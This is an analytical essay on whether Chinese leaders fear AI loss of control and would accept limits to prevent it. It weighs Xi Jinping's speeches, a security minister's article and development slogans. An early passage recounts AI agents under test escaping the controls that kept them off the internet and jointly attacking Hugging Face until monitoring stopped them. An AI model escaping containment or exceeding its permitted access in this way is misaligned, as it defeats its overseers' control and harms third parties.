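# Do China's leaders fear uncontrollable AI, and would they give up advantage to prevent it?

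## What is the difference between fearing uncontrollable AI and paying to prevent it?

The United States and China are the two leading powers in AI, and each treats the other as its chief rival. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping nevertheless agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Many arguments for going further start from the claim that China's leaders fear AI that escapes human control. Even if they do, they could still refuse to give up anything of value to make that less likely.

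Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) means that AI systems act outside human direction in ways that people cannot correct or stop. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes a similar definition from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, uses the phrase only for severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For such a case to occur, the AI system must be capable of undermining human control and tend to use that capability, and people must have deployed it somewhere with enough access to do harm.

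In July 2026, the American company OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI (2026) called this evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, put the number of agents that joined the attack at 700 in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

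The breach does not meet the stricter definition, because people regained control. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company stopped the test runs and quarantined the model. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in advanced AI, has proposed three grades (deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control), partly because existing definitions mix failures that already happen with failures that only far more capable systems could cause. The breach falls below the last grade. The Safety Report said in February that agents could not yet sustain the long autonomous operation that a severe case would need. That assessment now looks dated, because five months later OpenAI's agents kept up a coordinated attack for days.

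Losing control of an AI system also differs from losing the ability to influence the world. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) separates the two because writers often assume that one leads to the other. A ruling party has its own reasons to fear losing influence, since disruption caused by AI could end its hold on a country even if no AI system ever took control.

### The partnership argument and its missing step

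The partnership argument is that China can be a working partner in reducing AI risk because its leaders also fear that risk. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, made one of the clearest statements of this argument in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (September 2026). The paper argues that the two governments don't need to trust each other to talk about slowing the most advanced AI, and that "all that is needed" is for both sides to "comprehend the severity of the risks". It expects this of Beijing on the grounds that the Communist Party's core interest is to stay in power, and a rogue AI that spread chaos across the country would threaten its rule. It also cites a July 2026 speech in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

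Milder versions are common. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, reasoned that experts in both countries already share a general understanding of AI's harmful uses and the countermeasures, so China "might be ready" for official talks. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Ahead of Beijing*, described taking its work on loss of control, presented as a "common cause", to forums in Shanghai and Beijing. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, treats whether to cooperate as settled and discusses only where.

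Even if China's leaders believe loss of control is a serious danger, it does not follow that they will cooperate to prevent it. That conclusion also assumes that people who believe in a danger will accept the sacrifices needed to reduce it. The assumption hardly matters for an emergency telephone line, which requires giving up almost nothing, but it does matter for slowing the development of a technology that both countries regard as decisive. The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to discuss both measures.

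In September 2026, Daniel Remler, a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), said in an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* that the Party "wouldn't take kindly to an uncontrollable AI undermining its rule". But he called it "a huge leap" to conclude from this that Beijing would see an international issue in need of a negotiated solution, "particularly from a perceived position of disadvantage".

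That sentence contains two objections. A government that fears uncontrollable AI can try to deal with it at home, by supervising its own companies, without asking anything of a foreign power. And a government that believes it is behind may suspect that any agreed limit will keep it in second place. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same disadvantage. He told the Los Angeles Times that China seems more willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind. Both readings are coherent, because a limit that mainly slows the leader would benefit the country in second place, while one that preserves the existing gap would not. Much therefore depends on terms that nobody has written yet. Remler's objection leaves open whether China would cooperate, but it does show that evidence of fear cannot settle the question.

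In the Center for American Progress's reading, Beijing probably sees the greatest danger in an American laboratory rushing out a model under commercial pressure, and believes it has its own laboratories under control. If so, fear gives Chinese leaders a strong reason to want American restraint but much less reason to offer their own.

American officials make the same jump from the other side. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on September 8, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He did not say what Chinese leaders fear. Bessent and the think tank could agree about Xi's state of mind and still disagree about what Xi would do.

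### Three claims

It helps, then, to break the partnership argument's premise into separate claims.

The *fear claim* is that Chinese leaders sincerely believe loss of control is a serious danger. The *priority claim* is that they would give up advantage to reduce that danger. The intermediate *mutual-limits claim* is that they would accept limits that bind both sides and can be checked.

Fearing a danger is different from giving something up to prevent it. For example, a safety harness protects a roofer but slows him down. One roofer may fear falling and wear a harness even though he finishes fewer roofs. Another may be just as afraid but work without one because he is paid by the roof. A third may have no fear of heights but wear a harness because his insurer requires it. We therefore can't reliably infer whether a roofer wears a harness from how much he fears falling, or the reverse.

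The partnership argument leaves out the possibility that a government fears losing control of AI but won't give up an advantage to prevent it. A government could also accept limits on AI for unrelated reasons, such as holding back a rival or getting better access to chips. An agreement would then be poor evidence of fear, though it might still reduce the danger.

Suppose the second roofer adds that he would wear a harness if the crew across the street had to wear them too and an inspector checked. This mutual-limits claim is weaker than the priority claim because he need not fall behind the other crew. It still requires more than fear, since he has to work more slowly, let the inspector up the ladder and trust that the inspector is as strict across the street.

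Specialists who think China's leaders fear losing control of AI often doubt that they would accept binding limits to prevent it. Chan told the Los Angeles Times that China "is growing more concerned" with loss of control, but The Straits Times quotes him as calling a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". On military AI, Brookings' *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* predicts that neither side is likely to accept binding limits that constrain its own capabilities or seem to put it at a strategic disadvantage. It adds that Xi may seek official talks on military AI, partly to reduce the risk of loss of control. These are outsiders' forecasts and could be wrong, but it is consistent to expect China's leaders to worry about loss of control, and even to hold talks, without accepting limits.

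A verbal agreement can also fall well short of a mutual limit. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. It doesn't bind either government to much, because it has no text and no means of checking compliance.

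### What a state can pay with

Preventing loss of control of AI could mean giving up growth at home, advantage, or both. Growth includes higher productivity, new industries and better public services, while advantage here means position relative to a rival, chiefly the United States. AI contributes to both, and Chinese officials often name them together. In an article of September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, placed Xi's statements on AI governance within two aims, an "overall rise in productivity" and "seizing the initiative in global scientific and technological competition" (translated by David Cowhig, 2026, in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*).

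Slowing AI development can reduce China's growth without weakening its position relative to the United States. If Chinese and American developers all delayed their next models by a year, China would lose a year of whatever those models add to its economy, but the gap between the countries would stay roughly the same. If only the Chinese developers waited, China would lose the same growth and fall a year further behind. If Beijing held up a consumer chatbot for three months of safety checks, China would lose some growth but perhaps no ground to the United States. Strict domestic rules, even if costly to Chinese companies, are therefore weak support for the priority claim, which concerns position.

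Observers disagree about how much Chinese leaders care about economic growth from AI and how much they care about their country's position in it. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* quotes Xi urging the country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, but describes AI as a means for China rather than an end. The Los Angeles Times notes that China publicly emphasizes spreading AI through its economy over frontier research. If that emphasis is sincere, a limit on only the most advanced models would reduce China's growth fairly little. But the newspaper also reports that US officials have found evidence of entities linked to China trying to steal or replicate the best American models, which suggests that China's leaders care more about position than they say publicly.

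Trump has drawn the same distinction for his own country. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) quotes him as saying in November 2026, "I don't mind guardrails," but he would not accept "a deep second position".

### Whose words count as Chinese policy

Most of the evidence about Chinese leaders' fears is what people have said or written, and those people differ greatly in rank. Xi's own speeches are the best guide to what the leadership thinks, followed by readouts from the Politburo (the Party's top body of about two dozen officials), articles signed by ministers, ministry rules, the publications of technical committees, and the opinions of scholars and company executives. Trump gave a cruder version of this ranking when he said "whatever President Xi says goes" in the same November remarks.

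The Politburo holds monthly study sessions, chaired by Xi, on major questions facing senior officials. Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) covers the April 2025 session and notes that no other science and technology topic had received two. The main message of the readout, the official summary of the session, was that developing AI is a top priority, to be pursued through basic research, high-end chips, foundational software, tax incentives and government procurement. Xi also called for regulations and standards, but the readout contains little sign of alarm about AI among top leaders.

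Chen's article ranks next. It appeared in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Chen opens with Xi's instructions and tells officials to study eight aspects of Xi's statements, so he relies on Xi's authority there. Where he goes into detail, he speaks as the head of a ministry whose job is to look for foreign threats.

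His article also shows the danger of relying on summaries, which disagree about what worries him. The Los Angeles Times presented it as a warning that runaway AI capabilities could threaten Party control. Bloomberg's report, which ran as Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), describes a minister worried mostly about hostile people using AI for propaganda, espionage and cyberattacks. China Daily's longer account supports Bloomberg's. Fear of an enemy's AI is real, but the partnership argument depends on fear of AI that no one can control.

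Ministry rules are weaker evidence of the leaders' thinking than a minister's article, but unlike an article, they bind companies. China has had rules for generative AI since 2023. Documents from technical committees are weaker evidence still. One such committee, TC260, which sets national cybersecurity standards, publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which foreign analysts often cite. As part of their case, MacCarthy and Schonander cite Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who saw new guidance from a technical advisory committee as a sign that China was taking AI risks more seriously. That guidance is decent evidence of what specialists with official standing think, but showing that the Politburo agrees with them would take evidence from higher up.

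Scholars can speculate more freely than officials or executives, but they have the least power to commit anyone. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Rebecca Arcesati and Rogier Creemers, examines four Chinese documents on AI, which become gloomier as the writers' rank falls. In a readout from the State Council (China's cabinet) and in a vice-minister's remarks, AI is chiefly a way to transform the economy. A white paper from a ministry's research institute adds a list of challenges. The gloomiest text is by a professor and a master's student, who warn of American dominance, manipulation of public opinion and mass unemployment. Executives have a commercial reason to say less. Chan told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", which they already struggle to defend abroad. Their silence about dangerous behaviour in their own models is therefore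 poor evidence that they have not seen any.

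## What do Chinese leaders say they fear, and do they mean it?

Chinese officials have warned foreign audiences about AI escaping human control since at least July 2023. As far as outside specialists know, Xi first applied the phrase "loss of control" to AI in July 2026. Over those three years, the speakers rose in rank from an ambassador to the head of the Party, and the warnings became shorter and less specific.

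### The record from 2023 to 2026

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, gave the most vivid warning at a Security Council briefing on July 18, 2023. He said it was necessary to regulate AI and "to prevent this technology from turning into a runaway wild horse". He asked governments to "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur" and to rule out killing by autonomous machines. He also asked them to evaluate AI over its whole life cycle so that "mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". These quotations come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superhuman AI. MIRI chose them to make a case, but Zhang was clearly talking about machines that people might be unable to stop.

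Three months later China issued the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi describes as his own proposal. In it the foreign ministry encouraged countries to use AI to prevent AI risks, and supported United Nations talks about an international body to govern AI. The ministry also asked for steady improvement in four qualities of AI, its "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". The state news agency Xinhua still cites that line in *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026).

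Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 21, 2025, that if "this reckless competition among countries" went on, the world would see a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He wanted robust rules, made within the United Nations framework, so that AI would become an "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and not a "Pandora's Box". In the sentences that MIRI quotes, Ding attributes the danger to competition between countries and does not describe an AI system escaping control. He may have had that in mind, since hurried developers make more mistakes, but his words fit a worry about American export controls just as well.

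On January 30, 2026, Xi spoke at a closed-door Politburo study session on "future industries", which include quantum technology, biomanufacturing, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces, 6G and embodied AI (AI that runs robots and other machines). In the official readout, carried in UDN's *聚焦「十五五」…習近平：發揮比較優勢*, he asked officials to "guard against related risks" and gave no examples.

On May 31 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published the speech itself, and this version did contain examples. According to Sing Tao Headline's *习近平：超常规措施解决科技「卡脖子」* (2026), Xi wanted officials to look ahead and deal with "technological loss of control, ethical lapses and data abuse" (技术失控、伦理失范、数据滥用). The exact wording is slightly uncertain, because another source quotes it differently. *营造支撑未来产业发展的创新生态*, by Pan (2026), who heads a strategy institute at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, quotes what seems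 to be the same passage, but with a call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response instead of the list of risks. Either Pan or the newspaper probably shortened the original.

Xi's phrase about technological loss of control covered every technology on the agenda, so it could apply to an engineered microbe that got out of a factory as well as a robot that ignored its operator. The January readout left out a mention of loss of control that Xi had apparently made, unless an editor added it to the other version before publication. When a readout doesn't mention a concern, that is therefore only weak evidence that the leaders were not worried. This caution applies to the readout of the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI, which contains little sign of alarm.

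The most important statement is Xi's keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. Heads of state, heads of government and heads of international organisations attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called the speech one of his most significant public interventions on AI. Until then, his fullest remarks on AI had come in Politburo sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries.

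Near the beginning of the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi asked, "How to get along with thinking machines?" He then made four recommendations. The first was about openness and innovation, and the second, about a hundred words long, was about risk. In the second, he asked countries to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks" and to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end, he said countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati identifies this as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI.

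The Chinese wording is a little stronger than the English. Xinhua quotes Xi as saying that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control. MIRI goes further than either version, saying that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control". Xi presumably thinks loss of control is possible, since he asked for precautions, but he gave no view on how likely it was, how soon it might come or how much harm it would do. He also compared AI to a horse, as Zhang had, but more calmly, promising that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability".

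### What "control" means

The Chinese government has called for "controllable" (可控) AI for years. Arcesati points out that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, as well as human control of a machine.

An AI system can be controllable in one of these senses but not in another. A chatbot that does exactly what its users ask, including writing satires of the Politburo, is under its users' control, but the Party doesn't control its effects. An American model that ran a Chinese port flawlessly would be under human control but not under national control, because its owner could cut off access. A Chinese-made model that always followed the Party line could still disable its own off switch. The partnership argument holds only if leaders worry about AI that can't be shut down, but leaders who worry only about political satire could also demand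 "controllable" AI.

"Loss of control" (失控) sounds narrower, and Arcesati thinks that in Xi's speech it probably refers to AI systems that misbehave. But Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese-language literature. It distinguishes two aspects of the word's ordinary meaning: a machine may fail to work according to set rules or people's wishes, or people may lose the ability to operate and manage it. A delivery robot that drives into a canal is out of control in the everyday sense, but people can retrieve and repair it. Xi's phrase "forestall loss of control" is too short to show whether he meant recoverable failures like this one or failures that nobody could reverse.

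Xi also refers to "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), where the Chinese for "inherent" means roughly "arising from within". Arcesati sees the word as a sign that Xi might be concerned about flaws in the design of models as well as people who misuse them. Chinese engineers do use the word that way. *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (Ma, 2026) reports that Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a cybersecurity meeting in January 2026 that generative AI has an "inherent defect": nobody can say exactly where its safe limits lie. Wu said this is because engineers cannot remove every vulnerability from the computers that run a model, and because the statistics of their training data mean models will always produce some confident falsehoods.

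Two days after the speech, Xinhua's reporters explained inherent and secondary risks less technically. Their examples were technology ethics, data security and regulatory systems, the last of which is not part of a model. The harms they named were algorithmic bias, which could widen the digital divide; "information cocoons" that trap people among familiar opinions; and abuse of personal data. They mentioned once the need to prevent AI from going out of control and turning against human welfare, but did not say how that might happen. The laws they listed under the heading of human control deal with cybersecurity, deepfakes and generated content.

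Arcesati's doubt is about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. She writes that neither the speech nor other policy signals make it clear that China's leaders are concerned about alignment "as understood by the international AI safety community". She also cites an essay that the Party's top theory journal published the day before Xi spoke. If the essay reflects official thinking, she argues, the Party is moving towards a broad idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgment and power. A manager who approves whatever a chatbot recommends has given up control in that sense, even if the chatbot has always followed his instructions.

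Arcesati's doubt does not refute the claim that China's leaders fear uncontrollable AI, because a leader can fear a machine that nobody can stop without holding any theory of alignment. The doubt matters more for what a leader would do about the danger. Xi asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which suit a machine that malfunctions visibly but work much less well against a system that hides what it is doing from the people who monitor it. He named only ordinary safety measures, which suggests he was thinking of AI as something like a hazardous industrial plant. This isn't conclusive, since a keynote speech is a poor place for technical detail.

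### Chen Yixin's six dangers

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was much more explicit. On September 13, 2026, the magazine *China Cyberspace* released his article, whose title translates roughly as "Comprehensively strengthen the AI security barrier and promote AI's healthy and orderly development" (Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* gives the full Chinese title). Lily Kuo of the New York Times, in a report that Infobae republished in Spanish, called it the most detailed and most senior account so far of how Beijing sees AI's security risks. If Chinese leaders count runaway AI among the main dangers to the state, it should appear in this article.

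Kuo did not find a fear of uncontrollable AI among Chen's concerns. She contrasted them with the American debate, where people worry that AI might escape human control. Her reading matches Bloomberg's in Business Standard but conflicts with that of the Los Angeles Times, which wrote of "runaway AI capabilities".

The Chinese wording of Chen's list of six dangers settles the matter. The list appears in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a reprint on the financial site JRJ. It helps to ask who would do the harm in each case.

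Chen begins with political security. He writes that by June 2026, AI products had more than 500 million users in China, who were using over 140 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) every day. "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives could therefore produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, using faked video, generated text and large numbers of automated accounts. This would "directly threaten" China's political, institutional and ideological security. That is the sentence that links AI to Party rule, and the threat it describes comes from human enemies. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave Kuo the example of a deepfake of a Chinese official, perhaps Xi himself, making an announcement he never made, which spreads before anyone can correct it.

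Chen cites two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new phase of cyberattacks in which attack and defence are fully automatic and AI fights AI. This is probably the closest he comes to describing runaway capabilities, because he says the technology is advancing very fast. But he attributes the attacks to "some countries and organisations" that can now find software flaws in bulk. His worry about espionage is also about people, both foreign intelligence agencies that use AI to collect secrets and careless Chinese users who type secrets into foreign products. He also mentions "Lobster", the nickname of an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, because hackers could take it over and control a user's device. The user would then lose control of the agent because of a hacker, rather than because the agent acted on its own.

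Two of the remaining dangers concern rivalry between states, and both are reasons for China to develop AI faster. Chen accuses countries that lead in AI of using export restrictions, industry standards and closed models to hold others back. He also argues that AI is transforming war, citing the US-Israeli conflict with Iran, and that whoever has the better algorithms will hold the initiative on the battlefield.

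His remaining warning, about social governance, comes closest to a concern about the machines themselves. He mentions poisoned training data, "black box" algorithms that could amplify bias, and automated decisions that make it hard to establish who is responsible. He says the technology has developed faster than existing laws and ethical rules. But even here he does not describe a system that resists correction or acts on its own aims.

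The phrase 失控 ("loss of control") does not appear in Chen's six dangers. Bloomberg and the New York Times read them correctly, while the Los Angeles Times's "runaway" is at best a loose description of rapid progress in hacking tools. Citing Chen as proof that Beijing fears uncontrollable AI relies on that newspaper's word, not on his.

His remedies fit the same reading. According to UDN's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*, the first is to uphold the Party's overall leadership, with the Party in charge of the internet and data. He also asks for a platform to monitor AI safety, stronger research, better laws, public campaigns and more effective international cooperation. Lianhe Zaobao reports that he wants the research to cover computing chips and other core technologies. Most of these measures would help against foreign enemies, though some would help against an AI system that misbehaved, especially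 the monitoring and a request to study the potential risks of emerging technologies.

Chen's job shapes his list, so it is not a full inventory of what Xi worries about. But Chen was writing two months after Xi's Shanghai speech and OpenAI's agents' break-in at Hugging Face, so he already had Xi's phrase for the danger and an example of it. He opened instead with Xi's instruction to "firmly grasp the initiative" in developing and governing AI, as the first paragraph of Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) shows.

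### Do they mean it?

A government can easily give a speech, so the fact that Xi mentioned loss of control is weak evidence that he fears it. The audience matters more, because a government that talked about runaway AI only to impress foreigners would have no reason to raise it with its own officials. Zhang and Ding were both speaking to foreigners, and the 2023 initiative was diplomacy. Xi's January remarks are the best evidence of sincerity in the record because he made them to the Politburo, in a private meeting about technologies he was urging it to promote. He could not have gained credit abroad at the time, and the Party then published the speech in a journal that its own cadres read.

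The July speech was also still being cited in China months later. People's Daily's *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026), a November 4 article on cybersecurity, opens with Xi's questions about thinking machines. People's Daily's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), from December 1, opens with his instruction to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI "secure and controllable". The Party's newspaper is evidently not hiding the subject from Chinese readers. But "secure and controllable" is a broader phrase, which can refer to censorship and domestic chips as easily as to off switches.

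Xi's own return to the subject is more informative than the number of people who have repeated his words. Once the leader has used a phrase, officials and editors are expected to use it too, so fifty articles may reflect one man's opinion. In April 2025 Xi asked for AI laws and risk monitoring, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre. He raised technological loss of control in January 2026 and AI loss of control in July. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, noted that he had also given AI safety more substantial attention at a national science conference a few days before the Shanghai speech. In the past, she wrote, leaders tended to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it briefly and dutifully. Chan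 told the Los Angeles Times that loss of control was appearing more often in official speeches and documents, and that China was following incidents such as the Hugging Face breach "very closely".

The leaders' statements are weakest on specificity. When Chen writes about hacking, he names the models, describes what attackers do with them and says what they might attack. No Chinese leader has described loss of control in comparable detail, though Chinese scientists have. MIRI quotes Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist, warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". It also quotes Yi Zeng, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Both men belong to the leadership of China's AI safety institute, so the leaders could get a specific account of the danger from them, but they have not adopted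 one in public. Heads of government seldom discuss technical mechanisms in keynote speeches, though, and Xi wasn't precise about other AI risks in the Shanghai speech either, so his vagueness about loss of control is weaker evidence that he doesn't fear it.

Reports of what Chinese leaders say in private would be better evidence than any of this, but there are very few. An unnamed American official told the Los Angeles Times that Chen's article accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government about the growing risks. The newspaper did not explain how the official knew. The official's account makes it more likely that Chinese leaders privately fear propaganda, hacking and espionage, which are among the dangers Chen listed. It is not evidence that they fear AI escaping control, which Chen did not list.

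A Chinese foreign ministry remark from the same week sounds like a dismissal of AI's dangers, but it probably shows little about whether the government fears them. A spokesperson accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Kuo reports that Guo Jiakun, the ministry's spokesman, had just been asked whether China's AI industry threatened the United States. The timing and wording suggest that these are the same remarks, and if so, he was rejecting the idea that China is dangerous.

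### Other reasons to sound worried

Lu offers an explanation other than simple fear. While Chinese models lagged behind, she argues, decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low priority and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, a government that wants to lead has to engage with concerns that other countries share. She mentions the Call for AI Red Lines, in which more than 200 AI researchers and former heads of state urged the United Nations to set binding limits. Chinese leaders have a growing incentive to show such people that they share these worries, particularly in markets where China hopes customers will adopt its AI. Lu leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic".

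She is right about the timing, but it fits sincere fear equally well. A country that builds more powerful models gains more from sounding responsible, and it also has more to fear. If Beijing only wanted standing, it would have little reason to mention loss of control in a closed meeting about industrial policy, as Xi apparently did in January. If fear were the main motive, leaders would probably describe the dangers more concretely as Chinese models improved, and so far they have not. Both motives probably play a part.

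In Shanghai, Xi was promoting Chinese AI to other countries, which gave him a reason to talk about safety whether or not he feared the technology. He celebrated the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in the city, and promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, sees the organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to bring poorer countries onto Chinese technology.

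Talk of risk also helps Beijing argue against American restrictions. Immediately after saying that AI must always remain under human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. This is Beijing's usual complaint about American export controls, and Chen repeated it at greater length. The Los Angeles Times notes that because China publicly emphasizes applying AI across its economy, its diplomats can also present the United States as the country responsible for the most dangerous advances.

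At home, officials who want tighter control over AI companies can cite the leader's concern. Schaefer expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Reports have suggested that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese open-source models. Arcesati can't tell whether that discussion comes from genuine worry about alignment or from a wish to stop technology leaking abroad, and the same rule could serve both purposes.

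These motives are strong enough that Chinese leaders would probably have said most of these things even if they thought loss of control was a remote possibility. The public statements after January 2026 therefore add less evidence of real fear than their number suggests. The fear may still be sincere, since people often benefit from saying what they believe.

### How well the evidence supports each fear

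The evidence that Chinese leaders fear AI as a threat to Party rule is strong. The minister responsible for protecting that rule has described the threat at length in a Chinese magazine, naming specific tools and plausible methods. His remedies fit the threat he describes, and the one report of private thinking is consistent with his account. The fear is also unsurprising in a party that has always treated control of information as necessary for its survival. But these leaders mostly fear people who use AI, many of them foreigners. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told Kuo that Beijing would enter talks seeing AI safety as a matter of rivalry and not as a shared humanitarian mission. Leaders who fear this kind of threat can respond without Washington's help, by tightening censorship and building better AI of their own.

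There is moderate evidence that China's leaders fear AI escaping human control. Xi more likely than not considers the danger real and worth guarding against. The main evidence for this is that he seems to have raised loss of control of technology in private before he raised loss of control of AI in public. It is much less certain how serious he thinks the danger is. He has not said what he means by "loss of control", and nothing suggests that he considers it as serious as threats to political security.

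The Center for American Progress's argument from the Party's interest in staying in power strengthens this case only if the leaders believe that someone could build an AI system that nobody could stop. Xi's words suggest that he thinks this is possible. Two months later, his minister of state security listed the dangers AI poses to the Chinese state and did not include an unstoppable system among them.

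## Where do Chinese slogans rank development against safety?

People who doubt that China would slow AI down for safety can cite the slogan "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (不发展是最大的不安全). A leader who believed it could fear loss of control and still think slowing down was more dangerous. How much the slogan reveals about China's leaders depends on who has used it and which dangers they had in mind.

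### Who has used it

The clearest case comes from Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360 Security Group. *DeepSeek, AI model a transformative approach to global innovation*, an article in the Pakistani business magazine Profit, quotes him as saying "Not developing AI is the greatest insecurity". He was speaking at the Two Sessions of March 2025, the yearly meetings of China's legislature and its main political advisory body. Profit took its report from China Economic Net, a Chinese news site, and gives the remark only in English, so Zhou's original wording is uncertain. Insider Monkey, a website for investors, reports him as saying that the biggest security risk in AI is to fall behind. That may be a separate remark or a looser translation of the same one.

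Zhou belongs to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that does not make policy. There is no clear record of a minister or Politburo member using the slogan about AI, though one may have, since many officials' speeches never reach a wide audience. For now, the slogan is a businessman's message to the government and isn't evidence of what the government believes.

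Zhou was also talking about fairly ordinary dangers. According to Profit, the safety problems he discussed were hallucinations (falsehoods that a model presents as fact), attacks that manipulate a model, and unauthorized access to information. In China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025), he asked for flexible regulation that would tolerate a moderate amount of hallucination, because insisting too much on accuracy would restrict a model's creativity. Someone could agree with him on these points and still want strict limits on AI that people might be unable to stop.

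Gao Wen, who has more official standing than Zhou, holds roughly that combination of views. He directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, reports that he lectured the Politburo at its first AI study session in 2018 and co-wrote a 2021 paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most tasks. In December 2026 he told a Hong Kong forum that "development is the main thing" and that various worries did not justify holding AI back, according to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* (2026). The quotation reached the Russian site through a Hong Kong newspaper and a Russian news agency, so the wording is approximate.

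But Gao made an exception for systems that could change their own goals or go beyond the limits of their design, which are the systems most likely to escape human control. He puts development first for AI in general but would restrict the kind of AI that the partnership argument is about.

Another Chinese adviser, Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and the market to determine how fast AI develops. 72news.ru's *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026) reports that he compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety requirements have not prevented innovation. His view implies that development and safety may not need to be ranked.

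Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, argued for speed on different grounds in September 2026. He told the company's annual conference that Chinese developers could not yet perceive the risks at the frontier, so they should accelerate until they could. NOWnews's *放緩AI恐慌？華為狂打臉* (2026) adds that he wanted China to make its own chips, which Huawei sells. Xu thought the danger of uncontrollable AI had not yet reached China, but he did not claim that falling behind was more dangerous. His argument is weak because a developer who waits to perceive a risk may notice it too late, and an American system that escaped control could harm China however far behind Chinese models were.

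That same week, the foreign ministry responded to calls for slower development from the heads of several American AI companies without using the slogan. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that AI's development concerned "the common well-being of all humanity", according to Vedomosti's *Китай отверг призывы американских разработчиков замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026). He also asked all sides to work together on safety, as Amar Ujala's *डर ना फैलाएं* (2026) reports.

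### How the slogan works

The slogan resembles older Party sayings, the most famous being Deng Xiaoping's "development is the hard truth" (发展才是硬道理). Deng said this in early 1992, on a tour of southern China to revive market reforms, just after telling officials that stability was relative, not absolute. He meant that officials should not give up fast growth merely to keep things calm.

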